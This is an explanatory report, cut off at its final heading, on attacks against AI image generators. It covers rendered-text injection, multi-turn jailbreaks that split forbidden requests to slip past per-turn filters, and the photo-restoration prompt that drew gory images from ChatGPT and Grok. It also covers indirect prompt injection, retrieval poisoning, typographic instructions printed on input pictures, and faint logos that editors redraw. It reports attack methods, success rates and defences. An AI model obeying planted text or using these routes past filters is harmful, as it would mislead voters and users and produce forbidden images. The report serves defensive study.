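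Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this effect rendered-text semantic leakage in *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene*. They divide a request into the main prompt, which describes the scene, and the rendered text, the words the user wants drawn inside the picture. A request may also include instructions about the lettering, such as its size or position. In the poster request, the band and the green belong to the main prompt and "Bring your dog" is the rendered text. Leakage occurs when the meaning of the rendered text changes parts of the picture outside the lettering.

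Someone could write an innocent main prompt and put the forbidden meaning into the words the image is supposed to display. Li and colleagues call this rendered-text injection. When the user types the whole request, it is a jailbreak in the usual sense, but its cause resembles that of prompt injection. The generator receives both the instructions about the scene and the words to copy in one stretch of text, and nothing reliably keeps the two apart.

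#### How to measure the leak

Leakage is hard to measure because the picture contains the words. A model asked whether the poster has anything to do with dogs could answer yes just by reading the banner.

Li and colleagues therefore masked the text in each picture before assessing the rest. Text-recognition software finds the lettering in the finished picture, and a program blurs it. If the software can still read the words, the program covers the area with a patch of its average colour. A second model that can answer questions about pictures then examines only what is left.

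The tests covered 60 goals, each a visible change that the rendered text might cause. Half were local changes, such as adding a dog or giving a person a red jacket, and half affected the whole picture, such as turning it into a watercolour or moving the scene to a beach at sunset. The main prompts came from a pool of 72 templates, including shop signs, advertisements and film captions.

For each goal, the researchers phrased the rendered text in three ways: as a description, as a statement about the picture and as an order. They combined each version with each of two main prompts, one where the change would be plausible and one where it would be less so. That gave six pictures per goal and 360 per model.

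The judging model scored each masked picture from 0 to 1 on two questions. The average of the two scores was the picture's leakage score, and anything above 0.5 counted as a leak. A goal counted as leaked if at least one of its six pictures leaked.

| Model | Goals leaked in the best of six tries | Average leakage score per picture | Share of requested words drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 98.3% | 0.727 | 92.1% |
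| Nano Banana 2 | 98.3% | 0.669 | 94.3% |
| FLUX-2-dev | 95.0% | 0.644 | 55.6% |
| Qwen-Image | 91.7% | 0.535 | 57.3% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 78.3% | 0.379 | 73.7% |
| LongCat | 71.7% | 0.382 | 74.0% |

The first two models are OpenAI's and Google's commercial systems, and the other four are open models that anyone can download. In both commercial systems, 59 of the 60 goals leaked at least once. The first column is the relevant one for an attacker, who can make six pictures and keep the one that works. The average score in the next column is a better, though still rough, guide to how likely an ordinary poster is to go wrong.

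#### Is the effect real?

A dog might appear in a park scene whatever the banner says. To check for such coincidences, Li and colleagues kept the main prompt the same and replaced the rendered text with a made-up word or neutral text. None of these comparison pictures scored above 0.5 for the goal. They also used a model to score how well a text matches a picture, then subtracted the comparison pictures' score from the test picture's. The average difference was positive for all six models.

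Two of the researchers also looked at all 1,440 pictures from the open models. When the judging model flagged a leak, they agreed in 97.41% of cases, but it missed about 18% of the leaks they had found. The automatic score for these models is therefore more likely to understate the problem than to exaggerate it. The researchers did not check the pictures from the commercial models this way.

Another possible explanation is that the generator fails to write a word such as "dog" and draws a dog instead. This does happen in the open models, where the key word was often misspelled or missing in pictures with strong leakage. But it can't explain the commercial results, because the key word appeared normally in 92% of the strongly leaking pictures, so the model had written the word and also changed the scene.

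Across all six models, the meaning of the rendered text leaked for 94.4% of goals about overall appearance, 93.3% of goals about adding an object, and 77.8% of goals about exact numbers of objects. The open models also had some trouble with exact numbers when the main prompt specified them directly, so poor counting explains part of the lower rate. Leakage was stronger when the main prompt described a setting that suited the rendered text.

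#### Why quotation marks don't contain it

People usually put the words for a sign in quotation marks, and a human sign-painter would understand to copy them. In FLUX-2-dev, the open model that Li and colleagues examined most closely, a text encoder converts the quoted words and the description of the scene in the same way, into numbers that guide the whole picture.

The researchers looked at the predictions of FLUX-2-dev, a diffusion model, at successive steps. The rendered text's influence on the scene peaked at about step 20, while the lettering kept improving until about step 30, so the words had shaped the scene before they were fully legible. In pictures where a dog leaked into the scene, the model's internal links from the word "dog" also extended to the part of the picture where the dog appeared, which did not happen in a picture without leakage.

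This is good evidence about one open model. For OpenAI's and Google's unpublished models, a shared cause is plausible but unproven.

An input filter therefore can't judge a request correctly just by understanding its words. It would also have to predict whether this particular generator will copy the words into the image or act on them. A filter that rejected the word "knife", for example, would block a campaign poster against knife crime that needs the word on it. A chat model that rewrites the request has a similar problem, because if it changes text meant to appear in the image, the image will show the wrong words.

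Li and colleagues tested the harmful version of the attack with 120 requests for sexual, violent, illegal and hateful content and for celebrities' faces. When the requests were not rewritten, automatic checkers classed 61.7% of the pictures from the four open models as unsafe. The figure rose to 74.2% when a program could use the result of a first attempt to improve a second. When a language model rewrote the requests, the rate fell, but some attacks still worked.

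There are no comparable rates of harmful pictures for the commercial models, only individual examples. The 98.3% in the table comes entirely from harmless goals. The researchers reached both commercial models through a developer interface instead of a chatbot, whose own filters might stop many of the harmful pictures that the same leak could produce. Li and colleagues reported the problem to OpenAI and Google on 24 August 2026 and had received no substantive reply from either company by 15 September.

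## What changes when the generator follows a whole conversation?

Most of the attacks described so far fit into one message, but people seldom send a chatbot only one. The organiser of the village fair asks to change the sky, then the cake stall, and the system relies on session memory to apply each change to the same poster. That memory also lets an attacker build up a forbidden request over several messages.

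Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability*, describe such a system with a formula. In words, it reads:

image = output filter (generator (memory (input filter (messages))))

The input filter checks the messages, and the memory combines those that pass into one description. The generator turns that description into a picture, which the output filter then checks.

The weakness comes from the order of the steps. The input filter runs before the memory combines the messages, so it checks each one separately, but the generator receives them together. Only the output filter checks the combined result, which is already an image.

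### Full history, summary and retrieval

Zhao and colleagues distinguish three types of memory. The simplest keeps the full history by storing every message, labelled by author, and joining them all into one prompt for each new picture. No details are lost, but the prompt grows longer and old details crowd out the current ones. At the tenth request, the organiser's prompt still contains the striped awning she dropped after the third.

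With the second type, a language model writes a short summary after each exchange, combining the previous summary with the latest message, and the generator works from the new summary. This keeps the prompt short, but fine details can disappear, and a mistake in an early summary may carry over into all the later ones. According to Zhao and colleagues, DALL·E 3 used this method.

The third type retrieves relevant turns. The system converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks up the stored messages closest to the new one. A request to change the band's jackets would retrieve the organiser's messages about the band but not those about the cakes. The system can miss something that matters, especially if it looks up only a few messages, and the version in the study considered five.

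The researchers tested how well these memories work in ordinary use by switching the filters off, spreading requests over several turns and comparing the memory's output with the original request. They treated a similarity score of about 0.8 as a sign that the two had the same meaning. Summaries scored 0.817 on one set of requests and 0.755 on another, and retrieval scored 0.650 and 0.801, so both methods sometimes lose part of what the user wanted.

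All three types deal with text. Current products also keep pictures in memory, which a text-only filter can't check. Material from web pages and uploaded files may end up in memory too, which creates a separate risk.

### Why checking each turn fails

Suppose an input filter gives every message a harm score between 0 and 1 and blocks anything that scores 0.5 or more. A user sends three messages that score 0.2 each, so all three pass. The memory then joins them into one description, which goes to the generator without passing through the filter. The filter would have scored that description 0.8 and blocked it.

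The three scores add up to 0.6. The assembled request scores higher than that because harm can come from a combination, as with the mayor and the envelope of cash. Keeping a running total of the scores would be a poor fix because it would underestimate some dangerous combinations and penalise people for sending many messages. An organiser who sent ten harmless messages about her poster, each scoring 0.06, would reach 0.6 and lose access to it.

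Zhao and colleagues make the argument with a simpler assumption, that the harm of a request divides evenly over the turns. With enough turns, the harm per turn then falls below any fixed threshold. If the total harm is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5, two turns of 0.4 each are enough. The researchers concede that real requests don't divide so evenly. Their proof also assumes that the memory reassembles the meaning perfectly, and some of their attacks failed because it didn't.

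A check placed between the memory and the generator would catch the request in the invented example, since it would score the assembled description at 0.8. But it needs another model call for every picture, even when the user only wanted a darker sky. If the system keeps the full history, the text to check also grows with the conversation. With some kinds of memory, the combined request may exist only as numbers that no text filter can read. Zhao and colleagues give this as a reason why filters usually check only the current message.

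A crude check on the whole conversation could also refuse honest users. A history teacher might spend half an hour discussing the Somme with a chatbot and then ask for a picture of a soldier writing home. The request is harmless, but the check could refuse it because so much of the conversation is about death.

### An emulated chatbot

Zhao and colleagues built their own system, VisionFlow, whose memory and filters they could change. It generated images with Stable Diffusion 3.5, an open model. By default, it kept the full conversation history and filtered both text and images with the moderation models that OpenAI offers to developers.

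VisionFlow ran the steps in the order of the formula and did not add a message to the memory if its picture failed the output filter. The attacker saw either a picture or a notice that generation had failed.

The paper's introduction mentions 14 safety mechanisms, while its description of the set-up lists nine filters, three for text and six for pictures. The researchers tried these filters singly and in combination. Their main set had 100 forbidden requests about five unsafe concepts: violence, gore, illegal activity, discrimination and pornography. A second set had 30 requests and included harassment and self-harm. After a preliminary comparison of GPT-4o's judgements with human ones, the researchers used it to judge whether each picture was unsafe.

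A new attack that spread each request over several turns succeeded against OpenAI's two filters for 32.3% of the 100 requests, compared with 12.3% for the best earlier attack. It also needed fewer messages, an average of about 12 compared with 34. On the smaller set, the new attack succeeded for 28.7% of requests and the best earlier one for 16.7%.

Those comparisons mix the effect of the conversation with the skill of the people who designed each attack. A further test on the smaller set gives a better estimate. The researchers kept the system the same but had a language model rewrite each forbidden request as a single message, which succeeded in 16.7% of cases. The conversation therefore seems to have added about 12 percentage points, though with only 30 requests that is only three or four extra successes.

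The attack's success rate depended heavily on the filter. It averaged 45.3% when VisionFlow checked only the text, 34.6% when it checked only the picture, and 33.6% when it combined a text filter with a picture filter. Most of the combined filters' protection came from checking the picture, presumably because the pieces of the request come together there. The strongest filter in the study was LlavaGuard, a model that handles both images and language, which cut the rate to 22.7% on its own. A list of forbidden words let 48.7% of attacks through.

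Zhao and colleagues conclude that a better memory makes a system easier to attack, because it preserves what the user wants whether or not the rules allow it. Their results support this only roughly. When they reused successful attacks, retrieval was the safest type of memory on both sets, at 18.7% and 18.0%. Summaries did worse than full history in that test, at 28.0% and 25.7% against 26.3% and 21.3%, although full history was more vulnerable than summaries on first attempts. Retrieval may have looked safer simply because it forgot more, which would probably make it less useful to the organiser.

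Some attacks failed because the attacker ran out of permitted attempts before finding messages that all passed. In others, the messages passed, but repeated summarising had weakened their meaning and the picture was tame. Limiting the number of blocked attempts in one conversation would therefore make this kind of attack harder. The limit would barely inconvenience ordinary users if it counted only refusals, not the many small corrections that people make to a poster.

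### The commercial products of 2025

The researchers then sent the messages they had prepared on VisionFlow to three commercial chatbots. The attack succeeded in 48.0% of cases on ChatGPT with GPT-5, 52.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.7% on Grok 3. The best of the older attacks succeeded in 18.7%, 21.7% and 27.3% of cases, respectively.

Oddly, real products did worse than a system a university group ran on a single graphics card. Perhaps the commercial generators were better at interpreting the assembled request, or the commercial filters were less strict than OpenAI's moderation models. The prepared messages had also already been through those models, so they were not a random sample of attempts. Because the generator, memory and filters all differed, nobody outside the companies can tell which explains the gap.

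Even the names of the models are a little uncertain. Zhao and colleagues say the generator behind ChatGPT with GPT-5 is DALL·E 3, whereas Choi and colleagues identified it as gpt-image-1.

These rates are out of date because OpenAI, Google and xAI have all moved to newer chat and image models. The researchers also gave the three companies their findings and suggested defences before publication. The results are good evidence that the same weakness affected products from all three companies in 2025, but not of how often the attack would work in late 2026.

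### Defences against a request in pieces

Zhao and colleagues also tried defences designed for this attack. One measured perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a piece of text. High perplexity might reveal an attack because its fragments read oddly when joined. But people also write in fragments when they ask for something ordinary, such as a poster, and the check wrongly flagged many innocent requests that the researchers had spread over several turns.

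Two other defences did better. A memory scanner ran OpenAI's moderation model on the assembled request as it passed from memory to the generator, which is where the 0.8 in the invented example would appear. A caption check had a model describe the finished picture and then ran a text filter on the description.

| Defence in the emulated system | Attack success, 100 requests | Attack success, 30 requests |
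|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text and picture filters alone | 32.3% | 28.7% |
| Both filters and the memory scanner | 27.7% | 21.3% |
| Both filters and the caption check | 26.7% | 24.7% |
| Text filter and caption check, without the picture filter | 41.7% | 36.0% |

The memory scanner helped much less than one would expect from the invented numbers. In the example, the filter recognises the assembled request as soon as it checks it. In practice, the assembled text can describe everything a viewer would see in a violent scene without naming the violence, so it may also score below the threshold. Zhao and colleagues think this is why the scanner missed so much. A model better at predicting what a description will look like as an image might catch more.

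The caption check helped when added to the picture filter, but more attacks succeeded when it replaced the filter, probably because captions leave things out. An open-source checker, for example, described a Nazi salute as a wave.

The paper calls the memory scanner the most effective of these defences. That is true for the 30 requests, but on the 100 requests the caption check combined with both filters was one point better. Neither defence brought the rate below 21%. The comparison counts only attacks, so it does not show how many harmless conversations each defence would have interrupted.

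OpenAI's system now includes something close to a memory scanner, a monitor that examines all the text and pictures that go into the generator. In the system card for Images 2.5, OpenAI reports that 1.09% of prompts written to produce forbidden pictures succeeded despite all the safeguards with one version of the model, and 1.41% with the other. The figure for Images 2.0 was 1.64%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

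That 1% isn't comparable with the 48% from 2025, so it doesn't show that OpenAI has nearly solved the problem. OpenAI ran a fixed set of prompts, whereas Zhao and colleagues' attack adjusted to each refusal while they were preparing it. An attacker who can try again after a refusal is a much harder test.

### The photograph that nobody attached

A system that follows a conversation also has to work out what the user is referring to. It can't act on "Make that one darker" without an earlier picture, or on a request to repair an attached photograph without the attachment. If the image is missing, the system should ask for it.

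In May 2026, people on X were sharing pictures that ChatGPT had made when they asked it to restore a photograph without attaching one. ChatGPT invented a photograph, often a disturbing one, instead of telling them that the photograph was missing. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*, traced the trend to a post by the user Kris Kashtanova and tried the request on two chatbots.

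ChatGPT correctly told Gangwar that there was no image, and stuck to this when Gangwar insisted there was one. But when given a blank white picture, it produced an unsettling scene, which it later admitted making up. Gemini returned the blank picture unchanged, but with no attachment it invented several images, one of which Gangwar thought too close to illegal to publish.

The two failures need different fixes. Ordinary software can check whether a message has an attachment without relying on a model's judgement, and that check would have stopped Gemini. ChatGPT had a file, so the system would have had to examine it and conclude that there was nothing to restore. Gangwar suspected that the wording was partly to blame, because the viral request demanded a picture and discouraged questions, the only response that would have helped.

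Mindgard's researchers took up the trend in early May and changed the request slightly to get the gory and sexualised pictures that the BBC reported in June. Mindgard's founder called the request innocent-looking, but someone who had merely forgotten to attach a photo would not have written it. Mindgard's follow-up of 14 July, *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, explains that the altered request named no subject but claimed that the usual restrictions no longer applied. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) adds that the request misled the model about what the original photograph contained.

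According to Mindgard, OpenAI was slow to react. The Nigerian business site Nairametrics, summarising the BBC's report, writes that Mindgard warned OpenAI in May and received an automated reply. OpenAI's first attempt to block the request was easy to get around, and it added further safeguards only after the BBC contacted it. The company said it combined automated systems with human review.

According to The Indian Express, OpenAI attributed part of the problem to prompts that mention an image when there is none, and said it was working on having ChatGPT ask for the missing file. This is more promising than a safeguard that depends on recognising the wording of one type of prompt, because a chatbot that detects the missing picture can stop however the user phrases the request. Gangwar's blank upload would still need a further check.

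In its July follow-up, Mindgard found that ChatGPT still produced such pictures after a minor variation of the request. It inferred that OpenAI had put a simple classifier in front of the model without changing the model's tendencies. That may be right, but Mindgard could see only ChatGPT's responses, and it sells the kind of testing it recommends.

Mindgard had found the same weakness in Grok on 11 June and reported it to xAI the next day, again receiving an automated reply. When Axios tried the request, Grok refused repeatedly, and Mindgard said that repeated attempts could succeed. Both accounts can be true, because a generator's results vary between attempts. Without a count of attempts, we can't tell how often the request worked on Grok.

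### What the chat model adds to safety

A generator is not necessarily safer without a chat model in front of it. A chat model can ask which photograph the user meant, explain a refusal, and suggest something the rules allow. It can also use earlier messages to interpret a request. Suppose a user mentions that a picture of the mayor is meant to fool voters, and two turns later asks for a woman in a chain of office taking an envelope. The chat model has the earlier message in its context, whereas an image model that receives only the last sentence through a programming interface does not.

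Memory can also improve safety, because a chat model that has just refused a request can treat the next rewording with more care. VisionFlow could not do this because it dropped each blocked message before handling the next one. The emulated attacks therefore show how memory can reduce safety, but not how a more careful chat model might improve it. The three commercial products did have chat models, and the attack still worked about half the time, so having a chat model does not guarantee this benefit.

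Clarifying questions can also help an attacker. When Choi and colleagues disguised a request, ChatGPT offered several interpretations, and they told it to draw one. Their success rates varied with the chat model even though the image generator stayed the same, but that comparison didn't include prompts sent directly to the generator.

OpenAI's published figures for Images 2.5 don't isolate the chat model's contribution either, because they cover all the safeguards together. A fair comparison would send the same requests to the same generator by both routes in the same week, with an equal number of attempts on each. It would also count the harmless requests that each route refused, because a chat model can look safe just by refusing requests.

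The two routes are also becoming harder to separate. Zhao and colleagues describe programming interfaces as having no memory between requests. That is no longer true for developers who use OpenAI's newer tools to carry pictures over from earlier turns, and these developers take on the risks of session memory.

A company that runs a poster service can let customers chat freely or give them a form. If customers chat freely, the company should check the assembled request before generating each picture, and check the picture afterwards. The form would have boxes for the event, the date and the style, and the service would build a fresh prompt from it every time. It would be duller to use, but each request would reach the filter complete.

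## Can web pages, files or pictures take over an image request?

A poster service that builds every prompt from a form may still have no control over the web pages its chat model reads. Suppose a town librarian asks a chatbot to look up polling hours and make an infographic of them. If somebody has tampered with one of the pages the search returns, the infographic could show the wrong hours and lead voters to arrive when the polls are closed, even though the request was innocent and the picture breaks no content rule.

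The page might hide an instruction for the chat model or simply give a false closing time. A picture that the system reads could also carry words or faint marks that the generator acts on. Researchers have shown each of these effects in some part of a chatbot or image system. However, no research paper appears to have shown a web page changing the output of a deployed, search-connected image generator from start to finish. That possibility is inferred from the separate results, though someone may have demonstrated it outside the academic literature.

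### Where the source of a fact gets lost

The librarian's request starts a search, and the chat model receives text from several pages. At this point the model can still trace one closing time to the town's website and another to a stranger's blog.

The chat model then writes the image prompt, which describes the layout, the colours and the words to draw, such as "Polls close at 8 p.m." The generator can draw those words without their source, so the chat model can easily leave the page's address out of the prompt. The generator then draws all the times in the same neat lettering.

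Runware's developer documentation for Google's image model Nano Banana 2 shows the effect with a card that displays today's date. The prompt is the same with search on or off, because it describes only the layout and "the search fills in the facts". The model looks up the real date when search is on and generates a plausible one when it is off. Someone who received one of the cards could not tell from the picture whether the model had looked the date up.

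Segmind's *Web Search Grounding*, another vendor's guide, explains that image models return Google's search suggestions along with the picture, in a separate block of web code. Google's terms require an app to display this block whenever it shows users a result that drew on the search. But the block isn't part of the picture, so it won't be included when the librarian downloads and prints the infographic. The suggested searches also don't show which page a particular closing time came from.

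The model may not have searched at all. Segmind calls an ungrounded answer to a request with search switched on "normal, not an error". The developer could find out from the bill, because the search surcharge applies only when the model used the search. The librarian never sees the bill and might print hours that the model made up.

Google's Nano Banana 2 can retrieve real images from the web, as well as text, and use them as visual context for a new image, according to Schmid's *Developer Guide* (2026). Google's *Nano Banana image generation* also lists search grounding for the newer Nano Banana 2.1. A log of the written prompt would not show what a retrieved picture had contributed to the finished image.

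*InfoAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that splits an infographic into elements, such as a number, a label or an arrow, and records which source passage supports each one. An ordinary image prompt doesn't include this record. If the system can't link a factual element to a passage, it leaves the element out. Ordinary software draws the exact words and numbers, and an image generator supplies only the backgrounds and illustrations. With such a record, the librarian could trace "8 p.m." back to a sentence on the town's website.

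To see what the structure contributed, the researchers also turned the same plan into an ordinary prompt and had an image generator draw the whole infographic. On a benchmark of 600 requests, 5% of these infographics were right in every respect, compared with 45% for the layered version before any repairs. This gap overstates the value of keeping the sources, because the layered version also had software that could draw text exactly. On another 200 requests, which came with their own evidence, the rates were much closer, at 21.5% and 23.5%.

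The record helped more with corrections. Repairs raised the second rate to 28.5%. In 120 repair cases the researchers examined, a local repair changed 12.4% of the picture on average, while regenerating the whole picture changed 67.3%, which gives many more chances for new mistakes.

### Hidden instructions in text

*Not what you've signed up for* first demonstrated indirect prompt injection, on applications the researchers had built and on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which used GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page a user had open in Microsoft's Edge browser. The researchers found that instructions on the page affected the chatbot even when the user couldn't see them.

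The paper points out that attackers could use search engine optimisation, the techniques businesses use to rank higher in search results, to make a search more likely to find such text. If an assistant reads email automatically, the attacker could just send it an email.

Once the model had read the instruction, the researchers could make it summarise sources wrongly, hide some of them or insert undisclosed advertising. They also found that it might run further searches for evidence to support the planted claim. This would be especially bad for the librarian, because the chat model could find a second page with the same false closing time, and two sources would then seem to confirm the error.

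The paper shows that planted text can affect whether and how a model calls other programs. An injection could therefore, in principle, change the prompt sent to an image generator, request an extra picture or stop the chat model from making any. The researchers also disrupted searches by corrupting the queries or the results, which forced the model to make things up. If the model put invented times on an infographic, they would look as though they had come from the search.

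An injected instruction can also persist after the request that brought it in. The researchers describe attacks that copy an injection into a model's long-term memory, where it affects later sessions. They note that one ChatGPT plugin could save conversations along with the documents it retrieved. If an image product stored web text this way, a line from a page retrieved for an infographic might still influence a poster made days later.

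All of this is evidence that the attack is possible, but it doesn't show how often it works today. The researchers gave examples instead of success rates, and they tested products from early 2023 that mostly produced text.

The extra step from text to picture could make the attack harder, because the instruction has to influence an image prompt that the chat model writes for another purpose, and some of the attacker's wording may be lost. It could also make the attack easier, because a strange sentence in a text answer might make the librarian suspicious, while an infographic includes no reasons and has little room for wording that sounds odd.

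Another risk is rendered-text leakage, in which words drawn in a picture change the rest of the scene. Even if the chat model correctly treats a slogan from a website as words to copy, the slogan's meaning might affect what else the generator draws. Researchers supplied the words in the leakage experiments, so the results don't show how often this happens with text from a search.

### False polling hours without an instruction

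Suppose the town has three polling places, all open from 7 a.m. to 8 p.m. An attacker publishes a page about local voting that gives a closing time of 9 p.m. for one of them. The page contains no command, so this is retrieval poisoning.

For the false time to reach the infographic, four things have to happen:

1. The search returns the attacker's page.
2. The chat model believes that page instead of the town's website.
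3. The chat model puts the false time into the image prompt.
4. The generator draws it legibly, and no filter stops the picture.

The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier steps have succeeded. With invented chances of 50%, 40%, 90% and 95%, the total is about 17%. If training the chat model to prefer official websites cut its chance of relying on the attacker's page from 40% to 4%, the total would fall below 2%. The filter at the end would stop only 5% of the attacks that reached it.

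The second step matters more for a picture than for a text answer. In text, the chatbot can say that the town's site lists 8 p.m. and another site lists 9 p.m., and link to both. An infographic normally has room for only one time, so the chat model has to choose one, and the picture doesn't show that the sources disagree. People may forward the picture to neighbours who never see the conversation.

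The effect also depends on whether the wrong closing time is too late or too early. If the infographic gives 9 p.m., a voter who arrives at 8:30 finds the doors closed. If it gives 6 p.m., someone who works until 7 may not bother to go, and will probably never learn that the time was wrong.

An out-of-date page from an earlier election could lead to the same picture without any attacker.

#### Would the model notice?

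A model might reject a false claim that contradicts what it learned in training. In *False Claims, Credible Images*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such knowledge affects the images a model makes. They collected 1,000 false claims about real people, places and organisations, and five people checked that each was clearly false. The researchers then asked four commercial models to present every claim in ten formats that people tend to trust, including newspaper pages, public notices and phone alerts. Separately, they asked the models whether the claims were false.

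| Model | Recognised the claims as false when asked | Drew them as convincing evidence on a plain request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 100% | 77.0% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 100% | 55.8% |
| Grok Imagen 2.0 | 58.4% | 89.4% |
| Seedream 5.0 Flash | 45.9% | 73.2% |

OpenAI's and Google's models recognised every false claim, but nothing made the systems use that knowledge before drawing, and they still drew most of the requested pictures. In a separate check, all four models correctly recognised the vast majority of true statements, so they weren't just calling everything false.

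The experiment's results are probably too optimistic for polling hours. A model is unlikely to know when one polling place in a small town closes, so it would have nothing to check the planted time against. It would have to judge the sources instead, which the experiment didn't test. The false claims in the experiment were in the user's own request, whereas the librarian's would come from a search that she expects to return the correct hours.

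InfoAgent's record of sources would not stop the false time either. The system checks whether an infographic agrees with its evidence, but the researchers say this doesn't guarantee that the evidence is correct. It could link "9 p.m." to the attacker's page and accept it. If the librarian checked the record, she would at least see the strange address.

#### How often infographics are wrong anyway

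A wrong time on an infographic is weak evidence of an attack, because generators make many mistakes without one. The benchmark that Li and colleagues used for InfoAgent has 600 requests and 5,259 questions about whether particular details are right. Google's Nano Banana Pro got 90% of the details right, but only 49% of its infographics were entirely right. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 got 55% of the details and 12% of the infographics right.

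The two measures differ so much because each infographic has nearly nine details to get right. If a model gets each detail right nine times out of ten, and the mistakes are independent, about 40% of its infographics will have no mistakes. The real figure is 49%, which suggests that mistakes tend to cluster in the same infographics.

Both models have successors. OpenAI claims that ChatGPT Images 2.5 makes more accurate infographics, so a test of poisoning would need a new baseline from the same product, using unpoisoned pages.

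### Words placed in an input picture

The librarian might upload last year's infographic and ask for the same design with new dates. The generator would then read the picture as well as the prompt, and the picture could contain an instruction.

Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, tested this with photographs of faces. They asked for an ordinary change, such as the look of an old film photograph or a full-body pose on a stage. They also printed a short instruction for something else on each photograph, such as a hat, glasses, nudity or a different ethnicity.

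The researchers tested four openly available models, scoring how closely a picture matched a given word. The average score was between 16 and 18 for untouched photographs and rose to between 22 and 24 when the printed instruction asked for a hat. When the instruction asked for a bloody figure, the score hardly changed, and with one model it fell slightly.

These figures are hard to translate into a risk. The score measures resemblance, not how many people in the pictures gained a hat. The paper also reports only one score per model for untouched photographs, rather than one for each word, so comparisons between words are rough. Still, the score rose in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and word, and chance is unlikely to explain all of those increases.

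The researchers also asked the open models to ignore any text in the picture, but this made little difference to the scores. Larger and more solid lettering generally had a stronger effect, though a person would be more likely to notice it. In some of the researchers' examples, barely visible lettering also changed the result.

The evidence for commercial image generators is mixed and consists of examples. The printed instructions clearly influenced pictures from GPT-4 and ByteDance's Dreamina, while Midjourney and GPT-4o resisted them. ChatGPT's move from a separate image generator to a built-in one may have helped, but the examples can't settle this because they don't show how often each product failed.

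When GPT-4o answered questions about pictures, one printed instruction made it answer only "sorry" in 60% of cases, and another made it answer "unknown" in 76.5%. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 66.5% and 58%. When the instruction asked for the word "suicide", the rates were only 0.5% for GPT-4o and 1.5% for Claude.

GPT-4o often followed printed words in text answers but resisted them when it made pictures. A high attack success rate on a chatbot's text answers therefore can't replace a test of its image generator. A model that can read an instruction also won't necessarily follow it. Several smaller models in the study could read the printed words accurately but almost never followed them.

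A user may not see the same picture that the model processes. Many systems shrink large images first, which blends neighbouring pixels and can change what the image appears to show. Checking the original file would not reveal such a change. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) concerns attacks that use this effect on models that interpret pictures and on programs that browse the web. An image generator that shrinks its inputs might have the same weakness, but would need its own test.

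### Marks that the generator redraws

A picture can also steer a generator without containing any words. *Security Risk of Misalignment between Text and Image in Multi-modal Model* (2025) examines models that fill in a missing part of a picture according to a prompt. Even with the same prompt and missing area, the result changed with the input picture. The researchers concluded that someone who alters the picture can manipulate the result whatever the prompt.

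The best evidence that a picture can take over an image request in commercial products comes from Sun and colleagues, who studied faint logos that Google's and OpenAI's editing models redrew as visible branding. The researchers think this happens because such models regenerate the whole picture even for a small change, and can treat a faint background pattern as part of what the user wants.

The attack worked much better on pictures with plain backgrounds than on busy ones. Famous logos also appeared more often than the two the researchers had designed, perhaps because the image editors' training data included many pictures of products with famous logos. An unknown campaign symbol might be harder to secretly add to a picture than a car maker's badge, although the invented designs sometimes worked too.

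The 32.2% average for the tampered generator, one of the paper's headline figures, covers only pictures in which the generator successfully hid a logo, so the rate across all its pictures would be lower. The average also excludes cases in which a person could have noticed the logo beforehand. With those included, the rate was about 44% with either editor.

These experiments did not involve a search. The customer gave the supplier's picture directly to the editor to have it changed. But if such a picture were online, a generator that searches for reference pictures could fetch it by itself. The librarian would then get a company's logo on her infographic without ever having seen the picture that caused it.

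Whether the logo would survive is uncertain. A reference picture may influence the result less than a picture the user wants to edit, and the system may shrink the reference picture or combine it with others. Schmid writes that Nano Banana 2 can keep subjects consistent across as many as 14 reference images, so a faint mark in one of them could have little effect on the result.

### One planted page among a thousand

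A county election office might keep its notices as PDFs in a folder and let a chatbot search them. Some search systems treat each PDF page as a picture, which preserves tables and charts that plain text would lose. An attacker who adds one file to the folder can try to influence the chatbot's answers.

In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) added a single malicious image to a collection of 1,000 page images with 100 questions. They designed it so that the search would choose it for a particular question and the model that read it would then give the attacker's answer.

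The result depended on whether the researchers knew exactly which models the system used. When they did, they could adjust the image's pixels to suit those models. An older search model then ranked the image first for the chosen question every time, and two newer ones did so in 40% to 80% of attempts. When the researchers prepared the image on models other than the target system's, the search never returned it.

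A less technical method worked better for an outsider. The researchers asked GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a page that would rank high in the search results and support the false answer. Gemini's pages came first in 60% to 100% of attempts, compared with 20% to 40% for GPT-5's.

The system didn't always give the attacker's answer after finding a page. The researchers scored how closely each answer matched the one the attacker wanted, with 1 for an exact match. When the system read one of GPT-5's pages, the score averaged between 0.63 and 0.88. For Gemini's pages it averaged between 0.40 and 0.55, hardly better than the 0.46 for images prepared on the wrong models. The system was therefore good at finding Gemini's pages, but they did little to change its answer. Each figure comes from only about five attempts, so the comparison between GPT-5 and Gemini is tentative.

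The researchers also tried to make one image disrupt the answers to every question. This worked against the older search model when the attacker had full knowledge of the system, but the newer models never ranked the image first. An attacker with no knowledge of the system failed completely. Corrupting one fact, such as a closing time, seems much easier than taking over a whole collection.

The planted picture may be readable and contain nothing suspicious. *Vis-Poison* (2026) describes an attack that starts with a question, a wrong answer and a genuine picture. A language model plans a small, natural-looking edit that makes the wrong answer true in the picture. The edit can change words already in the scene, such as those on a sign, but can't add a caption. For the election office, the equivalent would be a photograph of the notice on a polling station door with one digit altered. The photograph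 would contain no instruction or odd pattern, so the system would have to check it against another source.

Both studies concern systems that answer questions in text. If the chat model gave a wrong answer and then used it to write an image prompt, the error could plausibly carry over into the picture, but neither study tested this.

### The missing end-to-end test

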